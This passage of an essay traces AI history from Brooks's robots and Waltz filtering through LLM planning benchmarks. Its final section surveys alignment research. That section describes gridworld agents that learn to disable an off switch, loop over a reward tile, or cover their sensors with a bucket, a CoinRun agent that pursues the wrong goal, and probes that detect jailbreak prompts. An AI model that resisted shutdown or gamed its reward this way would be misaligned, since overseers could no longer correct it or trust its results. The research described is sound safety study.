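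In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks also blamed the standard computer design, which he said had led researchers toward particular models of thought. He argued that intelligence in living things is completely different. He was impressed that insects fly and navigate with about a hundred thousand neurons and, he assumed, without complicated symbolic calculation.

His robots had no central description of their surroundings. Each consisted of many small units that ran at the same time, and a typical unit read only 10 or 20 bits. The units formed layers, each responsible for one activity, and the wiring determined which activity could override which. Kirsh illustrates the design with an imaginary insect that wanders until it senses sugar and then feeds. If something suddenly looms in front of it, the unit for stopping short takes control of its movement, and if a predator comes close,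 the unit for running away does. To an observer the insect seems to choose among goals, though no part of it compares them or predicts what will happen.

The real robots wandered, avoided obstacles and followed corridors. One of them, Herbert, collected drink cans in the laboratory's offices. The units that found a can steered the robot until the can was in front of its arm, but they sent no message about it to the arm. Other units monitored the wheels and extended the arm when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed when something between its fingers broke an infrared beam.

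Getting around offices that nobody had prepared for the robot was a harder test than stacking clean blocks on an empty table. A method that could not cope with clutter and moving people would probably have failed, so the robot's success is good evidence that its method could. Brooks wanted that success to support the much broader claims that the great majority of intelligent behaviour needs no symbolic representation, and that researchers could build complex creatures by adding one reliable layer on top of another.

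Kirsh replied that success in duplicating insect behaviour did not show that this was the route to higher abilities. It was an assumption that more layers would be enough, as it had been with more microworlds. He granted that a surprising amount of skilled activity needs no concepts. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, can often let the shapes guide each move. But a creature with the concept of red can recognize the same property in an apple and in paint, and can consider whether something it has never seen might be red too. Concepts also let a creature recognize that the person in front of it is the one it met yesterday. Kirsh argued that certain kinds of perception, learning and control either require such abilities or become much easier with them. He also rejected the idea that concepts are too slow for everyday use, since people composing a sentence choose among dozens of words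 within a few hundred milliseconds.

Kirsh framed Brooks's challenge as whether 97% of human activity is free of concepts. Even if it is, the remaining 3% may contain most of the difficulty, so the figure is little guide to how much of the work an insect-like robot completes. Bar-Hillel had made the same point about translation thirty years earlier.

Oren Etzioni accepted, at least for the sake of argument, Brooks's view that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but he denied that the agents had to be robots. In *Intelligence without Robots: A Reply to Brooks*, he proposed studying programs that act in operating systems and databases. Experiments there cost much less than experiments with robots. These systems are also real environments, built by people for their own purposes, and they can surprise a researcher in a way that a table of simulated blocks cannot.

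The blocks-world record supports part of Brooks's diagnosis, since Waltz's program left the hard work of finding lines in an image to others. But missing perception can't easily explain why Charniak's rules for understanding stories failed, because the stories came in a ready-made notation and required no seeing or grasping. Brooks had identified one difficulty that researchers had removed by simplifying their problems. Dreyfus and Simon had identified others, which a robot that collects cans also avoids.

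### The later career of Waltz's filter

Dreyfus came close to claiming that none of the blocks-world work applied to anything else, which would nearly complete the critics' case. He admired Waltz's program as an example of what researchers could achieve within a microworld, but he wrote that its techniques relied on the intersection of straight lines and had no use in a scene with curved objects. Winston had been far more hopeful, calling the work "a paradigm we can expect to see again and again", in vision and in the study of other intelligent systems. Dreyfus thought this praise obscured the real lesson, which was that a method loses its wider significance when researchers narrow its domain.

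Dreyfus was largely right about the catalogue of labels, although his suggestion that the approach could never extend to curves was too strong. Jitendra Malik published a labelling scheme for drawings of curved objects in 1987. The program's filter, however, worked by comparing each junction with its neighbours, and that procedure does not depend on blocks.

*Consistency in Networks of Relations* (Mackworth, 1977) turned Waltz's filter into a general method for what are now called constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, a program has to choose a value for each of several unknowns while respecting restrictions on which values can go together. The usual method, the kind of search Waltz had expected to need, makes a program repeat the same mistake many times. Mackworth's algorithms first delete the values that local comparisons can rule out.

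Suppose that talks A, B and C need slots at nine, ten and eleven o'clock, and that A must come before B and B before C. There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign the slots. The filter works like this:

1. A can't be at eleven, because B would have no later slot. For the matching reason, B can't be at nine.
2. B can't be at eleven either, because C has to follow it. B must be at ten.
3. A must then be at nine, and C at eleven.

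No guessing was necessary. Ten talks can be assigned to ten slots in ten billion ways, but there are only 45 pairs of talks, each with 100 combinations of slots. One full round of comparisons therefore takes at most 4,500 checks, although a program may need several rounds.

The filter alone does not always solve the problem. Suppose three talks must take place at the same hour in two rooms, and no two talks can share a room. No assignment works, but the filter deletes nothing because it compares only two talks at a time, and any two can take different rooms. The teaching notes *Waltz Filtering Process* therefore end the procedure with a search through the remaining possibilities.

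By 1989 Nadel could list uses of constraint satisfaction in scheduling events, designing floor plans and planning genetic experiments, as well as in machine vision. So the claim that nothing generalized is false, and Winston was right, in the plainest sense, that the paradigm would come up again and again.

Applying Waltz's method to scheduling was still not the transfer that the laboratory had promised its sponsor. A timetable is no closer to human vision than a drawing of blocks is. Dreyfus argued that the method generalized at all because an outside constraint, the laws of geometry and optics, governed its primitives. The scheduling example suggests a looser condition, which is that someone can write down all the rules. People make the rules of a timetable, and the method works there because those rules can be listed in full. The method had passed from one closed domain to others, and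 nobody had doubted that such methods did best in closed domains.

The blocks world deserves some credit for the discovery, because only Waltz's experiment showed how much the filter could do alone. It shares that credit with Richard Fikes, who had published a program for solving constraint problems in 1970, two years before Waltz's thesis. The filter also did not reduce the labour that Simon had noticed in SHRDLU. A person still has to decide what the unknowns are, which values they can take and which combinations to forbid before a program can eliminate any possibilities.

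## The first-step charge after general-purpose AI, 1992–2026

Planning researchers kept using toy blocks long after they had stopped expecting a block-stacking program to grow into a general intelligence. The blocks world became a standard test for new methods because its problems were easy to state and Sussman's anomaly had shown that a sensible-looking planner could fail with only three blocks. Decades of results on much the same task make it possible to judge how much evidence success on it has provided.

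### How hard the blocks world is

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, showed that the difficulty depends on whether the planner must find any plan or the shortest one. When the blocks are equal cubes and the table can hold all of them, finding a plan is easy. The planner can move every block onto the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so *m* blocks need at most 2*m* moves. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard. No known method for NP-hard problems is always correct and stays fast as the problem grows, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

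The difficulty of the blocks world does not come from clashes between goals, such as Sussman's anomaly, though it was famous for them. Gupta and Nau's simple method moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and otherwise puts an obstructing block on the table. It solves Sussman's anomaly in three moves, the minimum possible.

The hard cases contain what they called deadlocks. Suppose A stands on C and B stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can go to its place until the other has left, so one of them has to wait on the table. In general the shortest plan has

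*m* − *q* + *r*

moves, where *q* is the number of blocks already in place and *r* is the smallest possible number of these extra moves to the table. Here that is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. With a single deadlock, either block will do. In a large problem many deadlocks overlap, one well-chosen move can break several of them, and the difficulty lies in finding the choice that needs the fewest extra moves.

Gupta and Nau had asked several prominent planning researchers how hard it is to find a shortest plan when the goal specifies the position of every block. Although blocks problems had been a standard test in their field for twenty years, some thought the task was obviously easy and others thought it was obviously difficult. It is just as hard as the general case. The result also limits what a high score can show, because a program that has picked up the rule "unstack everything, then rebuild" will produce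 valid plans for any number of blocks without searching.

### Renamed blocks, 2022–2024

The programs that eventually became general-purpose were large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text. Soon after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for such models. Its standard blocks-world set has 600 problems, each with three to five blocks and a plan of 2 to 16 steps.

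The early scores were poor. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems when they were given in English. The experimenters then changed the names but kept the rules, so that "pickup" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "ontable" became "planet". GPT-4 solved one problem with these names and none when the names were random strings.

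This is close to McDermott's renaming test. New names would have made no difference to SHRDLU's behaviour, but GPT-4's plans depended heavily on the familiar words. The second score made it very doubtful that GPT-4 had come a third of the way to planning, as a reader might have concluded from the first score alone.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) updated these results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the original problems, but none reached 5% on the renamed ones. When the prompt explained how to translate the new names back into the old, GPT-4 still solved only 10%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions using a formal description of what each action requires and changes, so renaming does not affect it.

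Valmeekam and colleagues had long argued that language models produced plans by approximate retrieval of text they had seen. But their paper also reported the first tests of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. On problems with 6 to 20 blocks, its score fell to 23.6%. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified only 27 as impossible, and for 54 it produced a complete plan that could not work. A year later, *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reported that a system built on OpenAI's o3 solved 60% to 80% of the solvable tasks and identified all the impossible ones.

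Later comparisons suggest that extended reasoning accounted for much of the difference. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the success rate of GPT-4.1, which lacks this training, fell from 92% to 18% when the names changed. QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model, did well on both versions, though it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 word fragments to solve a renamed problem. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested an older model without such training, replacing the names a quarter at a time, and its success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%. They used only 40 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

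Two years of scores near zero on the renamed test would have supported a forecast that language models would keep failing it, but the release of o1 overturned that forecast. Dreyfus had made a similar mistake in 1965, when he took a slowdown as a sign that the limit was near. Valmeekam and colleagues said at the time that o1 was a new kind of system, which is a fair reply. But extrapolating from failure is usually unreliable for this reason, since researchers can change the method.

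### Frontier models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) used much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. The blocks tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received a formal description of the task, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but could not use any other software. A separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task, and the strongest of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

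These are the numbers of tasks solved in six of the domains, and in all eight together:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Running an elevator | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
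| Pushing crates in a maze | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| All eight domains (of 360) | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The longest valid plan, which GPT-5 found for the elevator, had 1,729 steps.

The result in the blocks row is less impressive than it looks. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often unstacked everything onto the table and rebuilt from there, a method that Gupta and Nau had shown always works. The classical planner had no such method and had to search. Still, nobody wrote the method into Gemini for this test. A general-purpose model already has much of the detailed knowledge that people had to supply to the programs Lighthill criticized.

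The test may also have appeared in the model's training data. Gemini often recognized the blocks world from its structure, even with random names. It never recognized the sandwich, spanner, elevator or rover domains this way, yet with random names it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks in them, respectively. A method that relied on familiar words would have done much worse, so these four domains are better evidence of general planning ability than the blocks world is.

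That study counted any valid plan as a success. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the shortest plans. In one series of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had to collect between 4 and 220 blocks from separate towers and stack them in order. It found the shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 blocks to collect, whereas a widely used classical planner had difficulty at about 25.

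Bohnet and colleagues are too generous in describing this as near-perfect precision. Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks in the series and found the shortest plan for only 21%. Each tower also held just one of the blocks Gemini had to collect, so Gupta and Nau's deadlocks could not arise, and a planner could clear the towers one by one. When each tower held two, Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58%, but it found the shortest plan for only 10% of tasks, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than the shortest. This work therefore leaves the NP-hard part of the blocks world largely untested.

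Classical planners also keep some advantages. They usually take seconds on one processor, while a frontier model needs a large cluster of chips. A model's plan also needs checking, because it isn't guaranteed to be valid. Models have persistently struggled with tasks that involve keeping track of many resources. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine older models, the best of which solved 63.4% of the problems. All nine struggled to plan for a robot bartender and a robot that tidies a house. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score with the rovers suggests that newer models had not entirely overcome this weakness, though Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

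### Dreyfus and Mitchell renew the charge

Hubert Dreyfus returned to the first-step fallacy in a 2012 paper. He defined it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. In his view, this claim assumes from the start that the last step will succeed. He added that there was no reason to think AI was possible at all, so it made no sense to talk of getting closer to it.

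Neural networks with many layers were by then beginning to overtake older methods in speech and image recognition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the charge to them in 2021. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* lists three systems that people had announced as steps toward general AI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Mitchell argued that networks often score well by learning shortcuts, statistical patterns that happen to give the right answers on a particular test, and then fail when conditions change. She thought that a game such as charades, which requires acting and sensing what others are thinking, was "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today". The main obstacle was still common sense, which no one yet knew how to give a machine.

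*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a reply posted online, accepts that the fallacy is real but objects to putting GPT-3 in the same class as a chess program. It guesses that chess-like games make up 0.001% of what a general intelligence should be able to do, and that GPT-3 had about 1%. In orders of magnitude, 1% is closer to 100% than to 0.001%. But the figures are made up, as the reply more or less admits, and counting in orders of magnitude assumes that going from 1% to 100% is no harder than going from 0.01% to 1%, which Bar-Hillel's warning about the last 20% gives reason to doubt.

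A better argument for GPT-3 is that it could learn from a few examples. A user could type two or three English sentences with their French translations, or a few sums with their answers, and then a new case. GPT-3 would often complete the new case correctly, although nobody had changed the program or trained it specifically for that task. It did this unreliably, but over a very wide range of tasks, a versatility that Minsky and Papert's programs had lacked.

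By the standard set out earlier, a success is good evidence if a dead-end method would probably have failed the same test. Deep Blue's victory does not meet this standard, because a machine built for chess can win at chess without being able to do anything else. A system meets it at least in part when it takes on tasks its builders had not chosen. Mitchell was right that GPT-3 lacked much of common sense, but the model was still a real step. Later general-purpose models, including those that now match classical planners, came from the same approach with more computing power and further training.

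### What a measured trend adds

Supporters of GPT-3 could also point to a measured trend in prediction loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The loss is the average, over a long text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, a model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 1, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 2.

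Over a wide range, loss falls with the computing power *C* used in training roughly as

*L* = *E* + *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where *E* is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and researchers estimate *E*, *a* and *b* from actual training runs. To take invented figures, suppose that ten times the computing power cuts the part above the floor by 10%. A hundred times the power then leaves 81% of it, and halving it takes nearly four million times the power. Progress of this kind is expensive but fairly predictable.

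Feigenbaum and Feldman's continuum of intelligence had no units. Nobody could say how far SHRDLU was ahead of STUDENT, or how far either was from a person, so no result could count against the belief that the field was moving along the continuum. Researchers can test a loss curve, by contrast, by fitting it to small models, using it to predict the loss of a much larger one, and then training that model and comparing its actual loss with the prediction.

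But a forecast needs evidence that the measured quantity is connected to the goal, as well as precise measurement. Stuart Dreyfus's monkey, climbing a tree to get to the moon, could plot its height against the hours it had spent climbing. The line might predict the next metre very well without being evidence that climbing could get the monkey to the moon.

For language models, that connection is real but loose. Models improved greatly at predicting text between 2022 and 2024, while their scores on renamed blocks stayed close to zero. The scores then jumped when OpenAI added a different kind of training. A forecaster with a perfectly accurate loss curve would not have known when this would happen. The curve also does not show the loss at which a model becomes generally intelligent.

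Planning may also involve several abilities that improve at different rates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to eleven fairly small models. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is possible and what it would change. They improved answers about which goals can be reached much less. If the same is true of frontier models, an average score could rise steadily while one necessary ability did not improve.

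The trend can also change. A new training method can make loss fall faster than the curve predicts, and a shortage of text or money can stop researchers from scaling up further.

### How the critics' claims have fared

General-purpose models can now do far more than stack blocks. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In software, models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are much less reliable at controlling robots, especially in places not set up for robots, such as ordinary homes.

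The critics' claim that symbolic microworlds were not the route to general intelligence has held up well. Today's general-purpose systems are neural networks, which learn in the way that Minsky and Papert had largely dismissed, and no one built them by completing one small world after another and joining them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had long distinguished the school of AI that relied on logic from the one that relied on statistics. The statistical school produced general-purpose AI first, though this does not prove that the logic-based school never could have. Minsky and Papert were also partly right about knowledge. They had expected a system to acquire much of its common sense by reading, and language models do, though from vastly more text than a million statements.

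Dreyfus's stronger claim was that digital computers could not reach everyday understanding at all. He argued that people can tell what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, none of which a computer has. As a prediction of what computers could do, this was wrong. Language models run on digital computers and have no needs, yet they can explain why Jack would not want a second top. His narrower predictions also failed. According to Papert, Dreyfus argued in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, but robots have since played it against people.

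A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models learned from text written by people who have bodies and concerns. That is true, and it probably explains why the text was so useful. But it means that a computer can get what it needs from the written record of human life without living a human life. His view is more plausible for robots, since their physical skill still lags well behind AI's skill at mathematics. But that gap shows only that physical skill is a harder problem or that researchers have made less progress on it.

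Another defence is that the models only appear to understand. Schuering and Schmid concluded in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) that AI had not completely disproved Dreyfus, because systems that seem to show common sense or moral reasoning do so as impostors. If no performance could count as understanding, none could refute Dreyfus, but his claim would also no longer predict that computers will fail at any particular task. He did make such predictions in his 1965 paper, about chess, translation and problem solving, and they turned out to be wrong.

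Early success can support a forecast, contrary to the broadest claim, which goes further than Bar-Hillel's argument requires. In 2021, it was reasonable to expect much more capable models because GPT-3 had succeeded at unfamiliar tasks and the loss curve had already held up in some tests. That evidence did not justify naming the year in which models would plan as well as Scorpion Maidu. Simon had much less evidence in 1957, with a few narrow programs and no measure of how far they had to go.

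## Gridworlds and toy networks in alignment research, 2016–2026

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of their work concerns systems more capable than any that exist, because a very capable system with the wrong goal could do great damage and might be hard to correct. They can't yet experiment on such systems, so they study weaker or simpler ones and hope that the results transfer. Sometimes they use a toy model, a small system built to isolate one phenomenon.

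In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues tried to turn broad worries about AI into concrete technical problems, such as how to stop a system from causing damage unrelated to its task. Researchers at DeepMind soon built simple versions of some of these problems in gridworlds, simulated environments in which an agent moves around a small grid of squares.

### A box in the way

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small games covering eight safety problems. In each game, a simulated agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In many of the games, it loses a point for every step and gains 50 points for reaching a goal. These points are its reward, which it learns to maximize by trial and error. The designers also keep a second score, the performance, which measures what they actually want and is hidden from the agent.

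In the game about side effects, a box blocks the shortest route to the goal. If the agent pushes the box down, it ends up in a corner and can never be moved back. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways, which the agent could later undo. The hidden score subtracts ten points for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the games, gives the totals:

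| Route | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box down into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

An agent that maximizes only reward takes the first route, gaining two points of reward but ending up eight points worse on the score that matters.

In another game, the direct route crosses an off switch, a tile that freezes the agent half the time. A frozen agent keeps losing points until the game ends after 100 steps, so the direct route earns either 42 points or −100, an average of −29. If the agent first makes a detour to press a button that disables the switch, it earns 38 points every time. The designers want it to leave the button alone, so their hidden score counts only the games in which the agent is not frozen, which gives the direct route 42 points and the detour 38.

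Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each game. Both ignored what happened to the box. In a boat race that gave points for crossing certain tiles, they went back and forth over one tile instead of finishing the course. In a game about watering tomatoes, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. A2C learned to disable the off switch, while Rainbow was indifferent to it, as expected from theory.

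The designers expected most of these failures, since neither algorithm could learn about the hidden score. Because those results were nearly certain in advance, they are weak evidence of how often such failures will happen elsewhere. The games were more useful as exact statements of problems that researchers had previously described only in words. One of the games, the boat race, copies a loophole that an agent had already exploited in a commercial video game.

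Leike and colleagues described the games as minimal safety checks, arguing that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a tiny grid is unlikely to behave safely in the real world. The argument is reasonable for agents that learn only from reward but less convincing for a language model, which may have learned from text that people dislike irreversible damage. Passing the games is weaker evidence than failing them, because a programmer who knows the hidden score can tell the agent to keep boxes out of corners. Leike and colleagues said that such a solution would not count as progress.

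Later researchers made the settings richer. The agents in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) worked in much more complex, changing surroundings and became good at their tasks, but they still caused large side effects. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* rewrites its five grid problems as office tasks, such as moving a database or handling support tickets, so the problems are still in use after the algorithms that first failed them have been replaced.

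### The coin at the end of the level

In the gridworld games, the visible reward was often wrong. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin. The training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. Then they moved the coin to random places.

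The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. They considered it potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm than one that gets stuck.

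A simple success rate doesn't show whether an agent is seeking the coin, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" both fit its behaviour, so they built levels in which it could pass through the wall. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. This part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the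 same reward.

This was stronger evidence than the gridworld failures. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in training, so the agent could have learned either, and only an experiment could show which. In a similar test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape.

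The failure was easy to fix in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the same remedy worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a growing region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

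So the amount of variety an agent needs differed even between small games. The remedy also depends on knowing what to vary. The experimenters knew that the coin and the wall always appeared together because they had arranged it that way, but nobody has a complete list of the coincidental pairings in a large language model's training. The CoinRun experiment shows that a correct reward does not guarantee the right goal, but not how often training produces the wrong one or how to find out in time.

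### Two features in one number

One hope behind interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, is that researchers could see a goal inside a network before the network acts on it. A network passes information between its layers as lists of numbers, called activations. Ideally, each number would represent one recognizable property of the input, called a feature, such as "this text is in French". This seems to be rare in large language models, where many of the numbers respond to several unrelated features.

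Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a possible explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, where the number of dimensions is the length of the list. Their smallest example has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and only one number to store them in. The network stores

*h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

and reads the features back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*), where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), this is what happens:

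- If only the first is present, *h* is 1 and the network reads back 1 and 0, which is correct.
- If only the second is present, *h* is −1 and the network reads back 0 and 1, which is also correct.
- If both are present, *h* is 0 and the network loses both.

Sharing the number is worthwhile if the features rarely appear together. Suppose each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. Sharing causes a squared error of 2 whenever both are present, so the average error is 2*p*². Storing the first feature perfectly and always guessing *p* for the second gives an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing is therefore better when *p* is less than one third. At *p* = 10%, for example, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 without it.

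Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce artificial data. Without being programmed to do so, some networks learned to store more features than they had dimensions. One network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the basic results.

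Experimenters could study the toy networks because they had made the features themselves and so had ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the method being tested. Nobody has this for a real language model. Elhage and colleagues were unusually clear about which findings they expected to transfer to real models. They thought superposition itself probably would, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, which seemed almost "too elegant to be true".

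If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it contained no machinery for, say, deliberate deception. One way to get such a list was to work out which directions in an ordinary trained model's activations corresponded to features. Elhage and colleagues warned that this would be a massive engineering problem, and that nobody would know how many features to look for.

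### Sparse autoencoders on large models

The tool that researchers adopted for this job is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations *h* from a language model and turns it into a much longer list *z*, from which it tries to rebuild the original:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

Training adjusts *E*, *b*, *D* and *c* so that *ĥ* is close to *h* while only a few entries of *z* are above zero at once. Researchers hope that each entry then corresponds to one feature, and that the matching column of *D* gives that feature's direction. They label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

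The method worked well enough on large models to attract heavy investment. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling it up as one of its two main goals. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested an autoencoder with 16 million entries. Many entries had recognizable meanings, and changing them could change what the model wrote, so to that extent the idea from the toy networks had transferred.

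In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported a harder test, comparing sparse autoencoders with a linear probe for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe learns from labelled examples how to combine the activations into a single score. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to work better on new kinds of jailbreak, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

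Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on the new examples, scoring above 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. Detectors that used several autoencoder features were nearly perfect on familiar examples but did worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also reported disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no way of adding autoencoders to simpler methods that consistently improved them. The DeepMind team decided to deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders.

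Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even an autoencoder that found every true feature might lose to a linear probe on this test, because a detector limited to a few features does not necessarily generalize better. This is a good objection to treating the harmful-request test as proof that the features are wrong. It is a weaker answer to the team's practical point that a tool that takes so much compute to train should beat one that takes little on some task people care about.

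The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data while preparing the test. A feature for question marks separated the harmless requests from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing the data also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could catch such mistakes too. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda 2025) explained that the DeepMind team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work it could check against concrete safety tasks.

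### Where the idea stands in 2026

Researchers have since found more uses for sparse autoencoders. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses their features to spot unsafe text as a model writes it. Researchers can also use the features to steer a model, changing its behaviour by adjusting a feature as it runs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that a better way of labelling features made steering about as effective as a standard form of light retraining. But steering can damage unrelated abilities, which motivated *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026).

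The larger hope of listing every feature has much weaker support. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which a language model reads the description of a feature and predicts when the feature will be active. Trained autoencoders scored 0.90, while autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored 0.87. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

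Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. For one Google model, the unexplained share shrinks as the autoencoder grows, but the fitted curve levels off at about 19%. That figure is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone tested, so it may not be a true limit. One possible reason is that real activations are less simply structured than the toy data, in which Elhage and colleagues gave each feature its own direction and made most features rare. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that a real model represents the number of characters in a line along a curve, which an autoencoder can only approximate with several separate directions.

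The transfer to large models was therefore partial. The toy networks showed that superposition can arise naturally in training and pointed to a method that finds many meaningful directions in large models. They could not show that the method would find all the features, or even that a large model has a definite set of features to find. A neuron can also respond to several things without superposition, if the network has no more features than dimensions but the features' directions don't line up with its neurons.

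### Should researchers practise on large models?

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra argued for working on the most capable models available. Cotra proposed choosing models that knew, or could come to know, more than some people about a particular subject, and finding ways for those people to supervise them. For instance, a person without medical training might have to get reliable medical advice from a model without being able to check it directly. Cotra thought this resembled the long-term problem in an important way, because people would eventually have to supervise systems more capable than almost anyone.

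Cotra argued that people learn most by practising on something close to the real thing. Work on large models builds practical skills and infrastructure that toy experiments do not require. Some good solutions may also depend on details of large models' behaviour that would never appear in a small model. Cotra accepted that large models take more time and money, and that a toy setting is sometimes the better choice.

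Defenders of toy settings replied that an experiment on a large model can succeed for many reasons, so its success is weak evidence that the idea behind it was right. They preferred to show an effect first in a simple system and then on real data. In a later exchange about interpretability, another defender added that toy problems are cheap enough for people without large budgets and small enough to isolate one difficulty. A new method often performs badly at first, and researchers can use a toy problem to judge whether it deserves more work, then drop it if it fails on larger models. A critic in the same debate blamed toy problems and hand-picked examples for much of the field's slow progress.

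The history of sparse autoencoders supports Cotra on one point. No toy network could have shown that a linear probe would catch harmful requests better than an autoencoder, and researchers had invested heavily in autoencoders before anyone carefully compared the two. Researchers can drop a method that doesn't scale without wasting much work only if someone tests it early against the simplest alternative.

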